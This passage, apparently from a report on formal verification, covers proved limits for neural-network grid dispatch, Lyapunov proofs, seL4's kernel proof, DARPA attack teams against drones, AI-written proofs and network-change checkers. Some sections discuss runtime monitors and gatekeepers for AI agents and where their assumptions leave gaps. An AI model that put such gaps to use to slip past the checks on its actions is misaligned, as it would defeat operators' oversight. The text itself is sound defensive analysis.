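Suppose a city needs d megawatts (MW), where d is between 60 and 100. A cheap power station supplies it over a line that can carry 70 MW, and an expensive station inside the city provides the rest. The best plan takes everything from the cheap station up to 70 MW and nothing beyond that. A very small neural network has almost learned this rule:

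cheap output = d − 0.9 × z, where z = max(d − 70, 0).

The factor should be 1 instead of 0.9. A demand of 80 MW overloads the line by 1 MW and one of 90 MW by 2 MW, but testing a few demands cannot rule out a larger overload at another.

Venzke, Qu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Power Flow*, introduced a way to settle the question. Each neuron in their networks computes a maximum like z. They describe it with a switch s, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities. For the neuron above, these are

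z ≥ 0, z ≥ d − 70, z ≤ 30 × s, z ≤ d − 70 + 10 × (1 − s).

Setting s to 0 forces z to be 0, and setting s to 1 forces z to be d − 70. A solver then finds the values of d, z and s that maximize the overload, d − 0.9z − 70. With s = 0 the overload is at most zero. With s = 1 it is 0.1 × (d − 70), which is largest when d is 100. So the worst overload is 3 MW, and the solver has proved that no demand in the range can cause a larger one.

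This is called a mixed-integer program because some of its variables must be whole numbers. The networks in the paper have 150 neurons and so about 10^45 combinations of switch settings, but the solver can rule out most of them in large groups. The whole analysis took about five minutes per network on average on a laptop.

Venzke and colleagues tested seven benchmark grids with 9 to 300 nodes and let each load vary between 60% and 100% of its maximum. For three of these grids, the table compares the worst violation among 100,000 sampled demands with the proved worst case. The figures are averages over five trained networks.

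| Grid | Generator limits: worst sample | Generator limits: proved worst case | Line limits: worst sample | Line limits: proved worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 nodes | 4 MW | 24 MW | 0 MW | 0 MW |
| 118 nodes | 149 MW | 998 MW | 16 MW | 511 MW |
| 300 nodes | 475 MW | 3,659 MW | 693 MW | 3,449 MW |

On the 57-node grid, the solver proved that no demand in the range could make the network overload a line. For the two larger grids, it proved that the networks were much more unsafe than sampling had suggested. The worst cases lay at the edges of the demand range, where random samples rarely fall. If the worst case requires each of 99 loads to be in one particular tenth of its range, an independent random sample has a 10^−99 chance of finding it.

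Venzke and colleagues also found that training the network on a wider range of demand than it will face in use partly solves the problem. On three of the grids, narrowing the range in use from 60–100% to 68–92% reduced every worst case by more than 80%. But the proof then no longer covers the days of highest demand, when lines are most likely to be near their limits.

### The full equations

These proofs used a simplified model called the DC approximation. It holds every voltage constant, so it could not have revealed the overvoltage that blacked out Spain. It also replaces the sine in the power-flow formula with the angle itself, which overstates the flow by about 5% when the angle is 30 degrees. In *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow*, Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis (2021) lowered the worst-case violations by adding the physical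 equations to the training, but they kept the same approximation.

Giraud and colleagues moved to the full alternating-current equations and to grids of up to 793 nodes. Exact mixed-integer methods become too slow for these problems, so they used α,β-CROWN, a program that calculates limits on a neural network's output. It encloses each neuron between two straight lines and combines the lines into a limit for the whole network. In the city example, the program could use z ≥ 0 to prove that the overload is at most 30 MW, or z ≥ d − 70 to lower that limit to the true value of 3 MW. Both limits are correct, so a proved worst case may be far above the real one. The program tightens its limits by adjusting the lines and splitting the problem into smaller parts.

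Giraud and colleagues also used such limits during training, penalising the network for the worst violation they could not rule out. On the 793-node grid, this reduced the proved limit on voltage violations from 53 times the nominal voltage to 0.35 times. On the 57-node grid, it eliminated line overloads. They describe the work as the first complete verification of all operational constraints for large networks of this kind. By this they mean that they proved a limit on every violation, but most of those limits are above zero. A voltage 35% outside its permitted range would be disastrous. The largest voltage violation in 5,000 test cases was 5%, so the true worst case is between 5% and 35%.

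This network predicts the voltage at every node, and all the flows are calculated from those voltages. But the predicted voltages fit a different demand from the one the network received. On the 793-node grid, total demand was off by about 1%, and demand at a single node was off by about 15% on average. If an operator sent the resulting plan to the generators, the grid would settle at different voltages from those in the proof, even if the equations described the grid perfectly.

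Giraud and colleagues also trained networks that predict only the generator settings and leave the voltages to a standard power-flow program, which balances supply and demand exactly. The program works by repeated approximation, so α,β-CROWN cannot prove bounds on the resulting line flows in advance. But an operator can check each finished plan against the grid's limits, and the whole process is still 40 to 140 times faster than conventional optimisation. For most decisions this seems the better choice, because it requires no proof about the network. A proof in advance is more useful when even a power-flow calculation takes too long, or when the operator needs to know beforehand that the network will always produce a usable plan.

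Work in 2026 has begun to fill some of the gaps. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searches for the inputs at which a neural network's answer differs most from the true solution of the alternating-current equations. The search can expose large errors, but it cannot rule them out unless it is exhaustive. *AC Power Flow Contingency Analysis Using a Single Deep Neural Network* (2026) certifies conditions on a neural network that predicts what happens after a line is lost. The proofs by Venzke's and Giraud's teams did not cover such outages, so they do not show that a plan satisfies the N-1 rule.

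### Proving that a controller is stable

Optimal power flow covers only steady conditions. Engineers need a different proof about the controller to show that swings die out after a disturbance. ARIA had hoped that AI systems in its programme would find proofs of this kind.

The usual tool is a *Lyapunov function*, V, which assigns a number to every state of the system, like the height of a marble in a bowl. V is zero at the desired state and positive everywhere else. If V also falls at every step, the system must approach the desired state, so there is no need to simulate every possible path.

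For example, suppose a controller turns a deviation of x from the target into 0.5x + 0.1x² one second later, and let V = x². A deviation of 2 becomes 1.4, so V falls from 4 to 1.96, but a deviation of 6 becomes 6.6, so V rises. V falls from every starting point less than 5 from the target, and the proof certifies only that region.

When the controller is a neural network, engineers often train a second network to serve as V. They must then show that V falls at every point in a region, including points they never tested. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how α,β-CROWN does this. The program divides the region into boxes and calculates an upper limit on the change in V in each one. If the limit is negative, V falls throughout the box. Otherwise the program splits the box and tries again, until it has covered the region,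 found a counterexample or run out of time. Engineers can add the counterexamples to the training data, then train and check the networks again.

The method has improved quickly. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) certifies regions 5 to 150,000 times larger than earlier methods did, and checks them up to 10,000 times faster than an older solver. But the machines in these studies are simple. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) uses an inverted pendulum and a system that follows a path. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that holds an iron ball in the air with a magnet. Three numbers describe the ball's state, and six describe the state of a drone moving in a vertical plane,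 another common test.

A power grid has far more variables, since even the simplest model needs an angle and a speed for each generator, or 176 numbers for the 88 generators in Giraud's largest grid. Dividing six ranges into ten parts each gives a million boxes, but dividing 176 ranges the same way gives 10^176. Tight limits make much of this splitting unnecessary, though probably not enough to check a whole grid this way.

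Such a proof also depends on the equations of motion. In the standard model of the western US grid in 1996, the swings died out, so engineers could have found a valid Lyapunov function for the model even though the real grid was about to break up.

Engineers can allow for some model error by treating it as a disturbance of limited size. Suppose V shrinks by 10% at each step and the disturbance adds at most 2. Once V is below 20, it can never rise above 20, because at 20 the shrinkage cancels the largest possible disturbance. α,β-CROWN can check a condition of this kind for every disturbance within the limit. This is a sound overapproximation if the real error stays within the limit, which has to be set from measurements of the real system. The iron-ball study and the work on larger certified regions both report numerical experiments, which cannot show that the equations match a real machine.

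### What the proofs take as given

The proofs hold only under conditions that the researchers fixed beforehand, and recent events on real grids have broken several of them.

| Condition | What the proof assumes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Each load stays between 60% and 100% of its maximum | Data centres in Virginia disconnected 3.8 gigawatts in July 2026 |
| Layout of the grid | Every line in the model is connected, and its data are correct | Operators reconnected 11 lines on the morning of the Iberian blackout |
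| Type of behaviour | Power-flow proofs assume steady conditions | Swings grow, as in 1996 |
| Power stations | Each one produces what the plan tells it to | Spanish renewable plants suddenly cut their output by about 500 MW |
| Measurements | The network or controller receives accurate readings | A meter fails, or nobody measures the rooftop solar panels |

A program can check the first two conditions each time it uses the neural network, and switch to the conventional solver if a load is out of range or the layout has changed. The program is then a runtime monitor with an excellent fallback, since operators already use that solver. But it cannot check whether a power station will follow the plan a minute later. A certifier would have to estimate that risk from the station's record and add it to P(not S), the chance that the model is unsound.

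### AI agents in control rooms

The AI agents entering control rooms are mostly language models that help people with paperwork and analysis. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, describes a pilot that California's grid operator began in order to check planned maintenance requests faster. DISTRIBUTECH's conference listing *Here, at last* reports that the operator has brought AI agents into the system that manages planned maintenance outages. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has built GridMind, an assistant that runs established analysis tools and discusses the results in plain language. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents a tool that helps operators interpret alarms. *Market Insight*, from the market-research firm Verdantix, finds that AI still has only a limited role in controlling grids in real time without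 a person.

The worst-case proofs used for dispatch are hard to extend to these agents, because a dispatch network receives a fixed list of demands, each within a known range, while a language model can receive any text. Checking each action the agent proposes is more practical. If an assistant recommends switching off a line for repairs, the usual N-1 calculation can reveal an overload. But it would not reveal that the assistant had misread the date of the request, because the calculation would be correct for the wrong day.

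Such mistakes may also be hard to trace. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that few utilities would be able to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why. Without such records, a utility cannot count how often its agent misreads a request, and a certifier has no data to estimate the risk.

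## The seL4 operating-system kernel and the limits of its proof

An AI agent in a control room is a program, so the computer's operating system controls which files, devices and network connections it can reach. Engineers can specify exactly what the operating system should allow, even though nobody can list everything the agent might try. They have done this for seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code follows its specification.

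Software is the easiest domain for certification because a program is itself a mathematical object. Equations for a power line only approximate the physical line, so an engineer has to measure how accurate they are. A programming language defines what each instruction does to the computer's memory, so the program's text determines the result. If a counter returns to zero after 4,294,967,295, the model can include that behaviour exactly. The configuration files of computer networks share some of this advantage, and ARIA moved to this easier kind of problem when it turned to cybersecurity. The remaining uncertainty is about things outside the text, such as the processor, the attached devices and what people want the program to do.

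### How the proof works

A kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every program on the computer. seL4 is a *microkernel*, which leaves as much work as possible, including the control of devices, to ordinary programs outside it. A program can use a block of memory or send a message only if it holds a *capability*, a token that grants a particular right.

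Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe the seL4 kernel at three levels of detail and prove that each more detailed level conforms to the one above it.

| Level | What it describes | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | What each request to the kernel does | 4,900 lines of logic |
| Executable specification | The data structures and algorithms | 13,000 lines of logic, generated from a prototype |
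| C code | The kernel itself | 8,700 lines of C |

The proof shows that each level *refines* the one above, which means that it never does anything the higher level forbids. Suppose the abstract specification contains a set of programs waiting to run and lets the kernel pick any of them. The C code keeps them in a list and picks the first. Let R(σ, s) mean that the set in specification state σ and the list in code state s contain the same programs. When the code removes the first program from its list, the specification allows the same program to leave the set, and the list and set still match. In general, if R(σ, s) holds and the code moves from s to s′, there must be a state σ′ such that

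σ → σ′ is an allowed step, and R(σ′, s′) holds.

Once this is proved for every possible step, every run of the code matches a run that the specification allows.

Klein and colleagues put most of their effort into proving *invariants*, which are facts that stay true whatever the kernel does. They proved more than 150, including that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an endless loop.

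Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, of which 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into general tools and research. The proof came to 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of the kernel's C code.

The proof assumes that every other program may make any change to the memory it can access, so it covers harmless, faulty and malicious programs without predicting what they will do. This sound overapproximation has little downside, unlike the one imagined for the Spanish grid, because the hardware keeps ordinary programs out of the kernel's memory.

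Klein and colleagues acknowledge that a cynic could say the proof establishes only that the code has the same bugs as the specification. They answer that the abstract specification is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation, and that it uses simpler concepts, which makes it easier to check. The specification also cannot contain certain low-level mistakes, such as reading past the end of a block of memory.

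### Integrity and confidentiality

Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, extended the proof to the compiled machine code and to security. The security proof covers *integrity*, which means that a program cannot change data without the authority to do so, and *confidentiality*, which means that it cannot learn data without that authority.

Refinement alone does not guarantee confidentiality, so confidentiality needs a separate argument. In the example above, the specification lets the kernel run any waiting program next. Code that chose the next program based on a secret in another program's memory would satisfy the specification but still reveal something about the secret.

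The confidentiality proof compares two runs of the system. If the runs differ only in the data held by program A, and A has no permitted way to send information to program B, then B must observe the same things in both. Slides by NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where the team worked, list the proof's restrictions: the system must not let devices write directly to memory or interrupt the kernel, and nobody may change the communication channels between the separated parts. The proof also doesn't cover anything B could learn by measuring time.

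### Attack teams against a drone and a helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested whether such proofs help against real attackers. It gave professional attackers six weeks with several vehicles and all the documents and source code (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). The attackers found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and took control of a small quadcopter in flight.

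Researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software. They proved that it was free of common memory errors and would ignore any message without valid credentials. The attackers had another six weeks and full access to the source code, but could not break in.

In the next phase, the researchers added a second computer that ran seL4 with two separate partitions, one for the verified, security-critical code and one for Linux and an unverified camera application. Boeing set up an unmanned helicopter in a similar way. The attackers now started with full administrator rights inside the Linux partition, as if they had already broken into it. They destroyed the camera application while the quadcopter was flying, but could not leave the partition or disturb the flight.

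The results are encouraging, but they do not show that a break-in is unlikely. Fisher and colleagues describe three such tests of the rebuilt aircraft in the first two phases, two on the quadcopter and one on the helicopter. Even if the tests were independent, three tests without a break-in would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a chance of a break-in as high as 63% at each attempt. A hostile government could also spend years, rather than six weeks, looking for a weakness.

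The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the proofs from the effect of the redesign, because the researchers had replaced much of the software and added authentication to a drone that had almost no security. The tests excluded attacks on the hardware and attacks that needed physical access. The proofs did not cover jamming, since they guaranteed only that the drone would act on a valid message once it arrived.

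An AI agent could run in a partition like the one that held the camera application. The kernel would then stop it from reaching anything it had no authority to use, whatever the agent produced. But if the agent had authority to open a switch in a substation, seL4 would let it do so even when doing so was dangerous. Fisher and colleagues describe a partial remedy from the third phase, a verified runtime monitor that overrides other software to keep an aircraft inside a set area. This works because the boundary is easy to state, but the safe states of a power grid are much harder to define.

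### What the proof takes for granted

The project publishes its assumptions in seL4's *What the Proofs Assume*. The table gives the main ones.

| Subject | What has to be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly code | About 340 lines on ARM processors are correct | People have reviewed these lines carefully but could have missed a mistake |
| Start-up code | About 1,200 lines put the computer in a consistent state | The proof begins only after they have run |
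| Hardware | The processor behaves as the formal model predicts | A chip is faulty, someone tampers with it, or a cosmic ray changes a value in memory |
| Caches and address translation | Managing them never affects the kernel's behaviour | The kernel uses them incorrectly |
| Devices that access memory directly | They are absent or behave correctly | A device overwrites the kernel |
| Information channels (confidentiality only) | The hardware model contains every way in which information can travel | Programs can learn things from timing |

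Such a list of assumptions is valuable because engineers can work on each one separately. In 2009 the proof also assumed that the compiler, which translates C into machine code, was correct. On some processors an automatic tool now checks the compiler's output, which makes that assumption unnecessary. Nobody could write a comparably complete list for a grid model.

But the list gives no probabilities, so it does not show how likely the model is to be unsound. The list can also be missing an assumption. The kernel relies on memory behaving normally while it runs, which the developers justify by proving a set of conditions. They had to work out which conditions were needed, and the proof checker would not detect a missing one.

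### The processor flaws of 2018

In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of processor flaws that affected most modern computers. To save time, a processor predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them before checking whether it should. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, and its registers and memory contain what they should according to the manual. But the discarded work can change what is stored in the processor's caches, which affects how long later operations take. In some circumstances, a program could use these timing differences to infer data that it had no permission to read.

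This did not contradict the seL4 proof, whose statements about registers and memory remained true. But it was wrong to assume that the proof's hardware model included every channel through which information could travel. This was a structural error, because the model contains registers and memory but no clock or other representation of time.

The developers had openly excluded timing channels from the confidentiality proof. Computer scientists had known about such channels for decades, but few had realised how much a program could learn through them. Someone who read the proof's assumptions in 2017 would have known where it could fail but would probably have underestimated the danger.

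Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's designers, has since proposed *time protection* with other researchers. The kernel gives each partition its own share of the caches that several programs use. When it switches between partitions, it also clears the processor's other short-term records and waits until a fixed time has passed. A proof then only has to show that the time a program measures cannot depend on another partition's secrets. It does not have to predict how long each instruction takes, which would be hopeless on a modern chip. This approach is again a sound overapproximation, but it requires a processor that can reliably clear all those records. Tests showed that common processors could not, so researchers added a suitable instruction to an experimental chip. seL4's published list still excludes timing channels.

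### Where verified software fails

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) provides some of the evidence on failed proofs that Littlewood and Strigini had found missing. The researchers reviewed the code of IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They also tested the systems under network and disk faults, and found 16 bugs in total.

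| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, a tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Interfaces to unverified code | 11 | Chapar's servers assumed a reliable network but used one that can lose or duplicate messages |
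| Verified protocols | 0 | – |

Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no mistakes in the protocols, which are notoriously hard to implement correctly. Comparable unverified systems have many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have worked very well for the parts they covered. But 9 of the 11 interface bugs could make a server crash or hang even though its protocol was correct, and some occurred under ordinary conditions, such as when a request arrived in two pieces.

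The specification bugs were less visible. IronFleet's code prevented requests from running twice, but the program still passed verification after Fonseca's team changed seven lines to disable this protection. The developers did not consider this a bug, because they understood the required property differently. People would have similar disputes over what the specification for a checker of AI actions was supposed to mean.

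The interfaces were usually only a few hundred lines of code, short enough for engineers to test thoroughly. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs, but they designed it after finding those bugs, so its detection rate for new ones is unknown. The sample is also small, and the systems were prototypes.

Compilers show a similar pattern. Fisher and colleagues report that researchers who tested C compilers with random programs found 325 bugs. Some were in CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof, but only in an unverified part and in its model of the hardware. Six years of computing time revealed no error in the verified parts. CompCert's developer later fixed the unverified part and extended the proof to cover it. Software developers can often do this because the component next to the verified one is usually another program, whereas a grid engineer cannot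 extend a proof in the same way to cover what customers do.

### Proofs written by AI

The proof for this one small kernel took twenty person-years, which is too much work for most software. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expected AI to change this, because a small, trusted program can reject any invalid proof the AI writes. Dalrymple's gatekeeper uses the same kind of check.

seL4 itself became a test of this idea. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, trained a small language model that proved 51.67% of 660 important seL4 theorems. The best earlier result was 27.06%, on a different selection of 340 theorems. Wizwand's *Automated Theorem Proving on seL4*, an online table of results, lists a method from March 2026 that reached 77.6%. These tests are easier than the original project, since people had already stated the theorems and built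 up a library of supporting results. Finding the right invariants had been a large part of the work.

By October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had used Claude to write 180 million lines of proofs about 123 open-source libraries, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026). At the seL4 team's rate of about 10,000 lines per person-year, this would have taken 18,000 person-years, although AI-written proofs may be longer than they need to be.

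Claude proved a much weaker property than the one proved for seL4. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that no input could cause a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes at 239 points where data enter the libraries. Testing could never cover so many inputs. But a program that always returned the wrong answer without crashing would satisfy such a specification.

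The proofs also assume a model of Linux and of RISC-V processors. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which run different machine code, so the proofs do not directly cover the versions on those machines. The security company Zellic has begun to address this limit with a proof about an entire x86 program running on Linux, including the standard C library inside it (Leip, 2026, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*). Experts guided the AI models that helped write the proof. Because it concerns the finished machine code, the proof does not depend on the compiler.

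Google DeepMind's system proved deeper properties of a narrower target, machine code from the encryption library of the messaging service Signal. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports 6.5 million lines of proof. The proved properties include *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a small program for one-to-one messaging built on the library, not the whole library.

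AI has also found many bugs while attempting proofs, because a proof fails where the code is wrong. The Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's project found several hundred, all of which fuzz testing had missed. These bugs were in code that nobody had yet verified, so they are not evidence that finished proofs fail.

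In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct reports errors in the definitions behind an AI-written proof. The proof checker has to accept these definitions without proof, and some of the errors made the theorems weaker than intended. Succinct never caught Claude taking a dishonest shortcut. In some places, Claude proved the stronger, intended statement even though a mistaken definition would have let it prove less.

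In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to writing specifications and models. Their employer sells verification services, but the Signal project supports their conclusion. The project's 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions that people have to trust, which is three times the length of seL4's C code. Succinct recommends that people write this trusted part by hand and leave only the proofs to AI.

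## Automatic checks on changes to large computer networks

A specification for a computer network can be as short as "no outside machine can reach this database", but an accurate model of the network is harder to write. Routers, the devices that pass packets of data towards their destination, follow configuration files that can be thousands of lines long. A program can read those files, but manufacturers do not fully document how their routers interpret them. One wrong line can expose private data or cut off customers, so several large companies check changes against a model before making them.

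### From settings to a formula

Suppose a company's firewall applies the first of these rules that matches a packet:

1. Allow packets from the company's offices to the database.
2. Allow packets to port 443, the usual port for secure web traffic.
3. Block everything else.

Write O for "the packet comes from an office", D for "it is addressed to the database" and W for "it is addressed to port 443". The firewall lets a packet through if

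(O and D) or W.

To find out whether an outside machine can reach the database, a solver looks for a packet that satisfies

(not O) and D and [(O and D) or W].

Since O is false, the first half of the bracket is false too, which leaves "not O, and D, and W". Any outside packet addressed to port 443 on the database is a solution. The engineer meant rule 2 to open only the company's web server. Once the engineer limits rule 2 to that server, it can no longer match a packet addressed to the database. The formula then has no solution, so the solver has proved that the firewall blocks every outside packet to the database. Testing could not have shown this, because a packet to one address can have 2^64 combinations of source address and port numbers, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 585 years.

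In a real network, the checker must first work out where packets go. Routers exchange messages listing the addresses they can reach, and each router builds a forwarding table from the messages it receives. The open-source tool Batfish simulates this exchange using the configuration files. It then starts with a set of packets at one entry point, passes the set from router to router, and removes the packets that each table or firewall would drop. The packets left at the database are the ones that can reach it. Batfish stores each set as a formula about the bits in a packet's header, so it never has to list the packets individually.

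### Systems in daily use

Amazon's cloud customers write policies that state who may use their data and machines. All Things Distributed's *Proving security at scale with automated reasoning* (2019) introduced two of Amazon's tools. Zelkova translates access policies into formulas, and Tiros determines which machines can reach each other over the network. Whalen's *SAT and SMT Solving at Cloud Scale* reports that by 2023 Amazon was running solvers more than a billion times a day for policies, network protections and other checks. IT Brew's *how aws iam stays busy behind the scenes* (2025) reports that Amazon's access system, which enforces the policies, handles 1.2 billion requests a second, three times as many as in 2021.

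Amazon's Access Analyzer uses Zelkova to list who outside a customer's organisation can reach each resource, and the customer decides whether that access is intended. Customers don't have to write a formal specification, which most would struggle to do. In June 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud business, added a list of who inside the organisation has access. But Access Analyzer examines policies only after they change. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* says that an update can take up to 30 minutes, or 24 hours for one type of policy, so a mistake could expose data in the meantime. For storage, Amazon also runs Zelkova when a customer submits a new policy. If the solvers run out of time, Amazon treats the policy as allowing public access. This is safer than treating it as private, but it can lock out legitimate users.

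Batfish has a user community of more than 1,700 network engineers. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of Batfish on 11 real networks. The largest had 2,735 devices and nearly 16 million routes, and Batfish could model it and answer 100 questions about reachability in five minutes on a laptop.

The Chinese company Alibaba built a checker, Hoyan, for the network that connects its data centres. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that this network grew from a few hundred routers in 2017 to more than 2,000 by the end of 2024. Hoyan checks roughly 100 changes a week. Engineers submit the riskier ones by hand, and the software that carries out low-risk changes calls Hoyan automatically. These automatic checks resemble the gatekeeper that Dalrymple proposed, except that they apply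 to ordinary automation instead of an AI system. Misconfiguration used to cause 56% of Alibaba's network incidents and now causes 5%, though these shares don't show how far the number of incidents fell. Most of the remaining 5% involve settings that Hoyan does not model.

Hoyan also checks what happens when links fail. Suppose data can reach a router only over link 4, and before that over either link 1 or links 2 and 3 together. Hoyan attaches a condition to the route:

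link 4 and (link 1 or (link 2 and link 3)).

The condition shows that link 4 is the only link whose loss alone would cut the router off. In 2020, Hoyan took about four hours to check Alibaba's whole network against every combination of up to three failed links. A network with 1,000 links has about 166 million combinations of three. Power grid operators usually cannot check even every pair of failures.

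In *A General Approach to Network Configuration Verification*, Beckett, Gupta and colleagues (2017) instead put the whole network into one formula, using their tool Minesweeper. In *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage*, Ye, Yu and colleagues (2020) found that Minesweeper could not finish within 24 hours on less than a tenth of Alibaba's network. Unlike Hoyan, though, Minesweeper can account for any routes that neighbouring companies might announce. A change that passes Hoyan's check is verified only for the announcements Hoyan was given, and a neighbour can change those at any time.

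### How real routers differ from their models

Brown and colleagues found that most of their modelling errors came from situations that router manufacturers had never documented. Software bugs and changes between versions, which many people expect to make such models fail, were rarely the cause. For example, a configuration may tell a router to filter a neighbour's routes through a policy that nobody has defined. Some routers might then accept every route and others none.

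A typing error in a policy's name can result in an undefined policy, and Yuan and colleagues found such errors in real change plans. A checker's model is least reliable for configurations that contain mistakes, which is where correct judgments matter most. The chance that the model is unsound, P(not S), may be much higher for a faulty plan than for a typical one.

Since 2019 the Batfish team has looked for these differences systematically. Engineers build small test networks that run the manufacturers' own software, using both recommended settings and deliberate departures from them. They record the resulting routes and compare them with Batfish's predictions. The team keeps these records, along with data from live networks, and repeats the comparisons every day to catch errors introduced by changes to Batfish.

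The team also compares two separate programs within Batfish that trace packets through the network. The comparison has exposed errors in complex features, but both programs start from the same simulated forwarding tables, so their agreement is no evidence that the tables are right. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not guarantee a correct model. They do not report how many differences they found, and they judge their success partly by how rarely users report problems, which leaves out errors that no user has noticed.

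When Ye and colleagues at Alibaba first compared the routes Hoyan predicted with the real ones, at most half of the predictions were right for half of the network's address blocks. They traced the errors largely to eight router behaviours that differ between manufacturers. The most widespread was the handling of packets that match no filtering rule, which some routers forward and others drop. It affected 87.5% of Alibaba's routers, while the rarest affected 1.3%. Six months after the team began correcting the model, every prediction was right for 95% of the address blocks.

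The cause of an error is hard to find because the error often shows up several routers away. Suppose one router removes a label from a route, and a router two steps later rejects routes without that label. The second router lacks a route that the model predicts it should have, but the first one caused the difference. Hoyan compares every property of the route at each router and finds the first place where the model and the network disagree. Engineers then correct the model of that type of router. Each of the eight corrections took between 13 and 66 lines of code.

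Ye and colleagues wrote that Hoyan had made no false approvals or false alarms in the previous year, and blamed the remaining inaccuracy on incomplete input data. Later experience partly supports their account. Over about six months in 2022 and 2023, the team recorded the causes of further errors.

| Source of the error | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Monitoring data, such as missing routes or an outdated map of the network | 54% |
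| Mistakes in reading configuration files or preparing the input | 19% |
| The simulation itself, including undocumented router behaviour (6%) | 19% |
| Unknown | 8% |

The percentages fit a total of 52 issues, of which three concerned undocumented behaviour. Structural error was the main problem in 2020, but wrong inputs had overtaken it by 2023. Structural errors still occur. Yuan and colleagues list 16 newly discovered behaviours, and Alibaba's next-generation network keeps adding equipment and features. In one case, Hoyan predicted that a router would split traffic between two links, but the router sent it all over one. The router's manufacturer treats certain paths as having no routing cost, while the other manufacturers do not. The team noticed the error because Hoyan compares the predicted load on every link with the measured load each day.

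Operators also use Hoyan as a runtime monitor. After some changes, they compare its predictions with the live network within minutes, so they can undo a change if the two differ.

Network engineers can test their models much more easily than grid engineers can, because they can run a router's actual software in a laboratory and give it a faulty configuration without harming anyone. They can also make the network easier to model, as some Batfish users do by preferring settings that the tool supports. Requiring data centres to stay connected when the grid's voltage dips likewise makes the grid easier to model.

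Even so, the evidence supports only moderate claims. By the 3/n rule, at 100 checked changes a week without a failure, it would take about 30 weeks to support an upper limit of one in 1,000 on the failure rate, and more than 570 years to support a limit of one in a million. The daily comparisons add far more data, but they are not independent trials because many routes pass through the same routers.

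### Specifications that leave something out

Short specifications can still be ambiguous. Brown and colleagues point out that "the machines in group A should reach the machines in group B" has at least four meanings, depending on whether "the machines" means all or some of the machines in each group.

Specifications can also be incomplete. One Alibaba operator correctly described the routes that a change was meant to alter but forgot to require that all other routes stay the same. The plan passed Hoyan's checks, the change altered other routes, and the operators had to reverse it. The team now adds "others do not change" by default.

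This requirement also helped explain a problem with another plan, which was meant to move some traffic to a different internet provider. Hoyan confirmed that the chosen traffic would move but also predicted overloaded links. When the operator added the requirement that other routes stay the same, Hoyan showed that much more traffic would move too. The operator had used a command for the older type of internet address, and that manufacturer's routers then apply the change to every address of the newer type.

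### Two outages in which the checker failed

With terms added for a faulty verifier and an incomplete specification, the limit on total risk becomes

P(harm) ≤ b + P(not S) + P(verifier fails) + P(specification omits the harm).

Here b is the risk proved inside the model. The change that Alibaba had to reverse falls under the last term, and two much larger failures fall under the other terms.

On 4 October 2021, during routine maintenance, someone at Facebook issued a command to assess the capacity of the network connecting its data centres. The command disconnected them all. Facebook (2021) said the next day that an audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug kept it from doing so. By that account, the failure counts towards P(verifier fails). Facebook declined to give Communications of the ACM further details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tool misjudged the command or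 recognised the danger and failed to block it.

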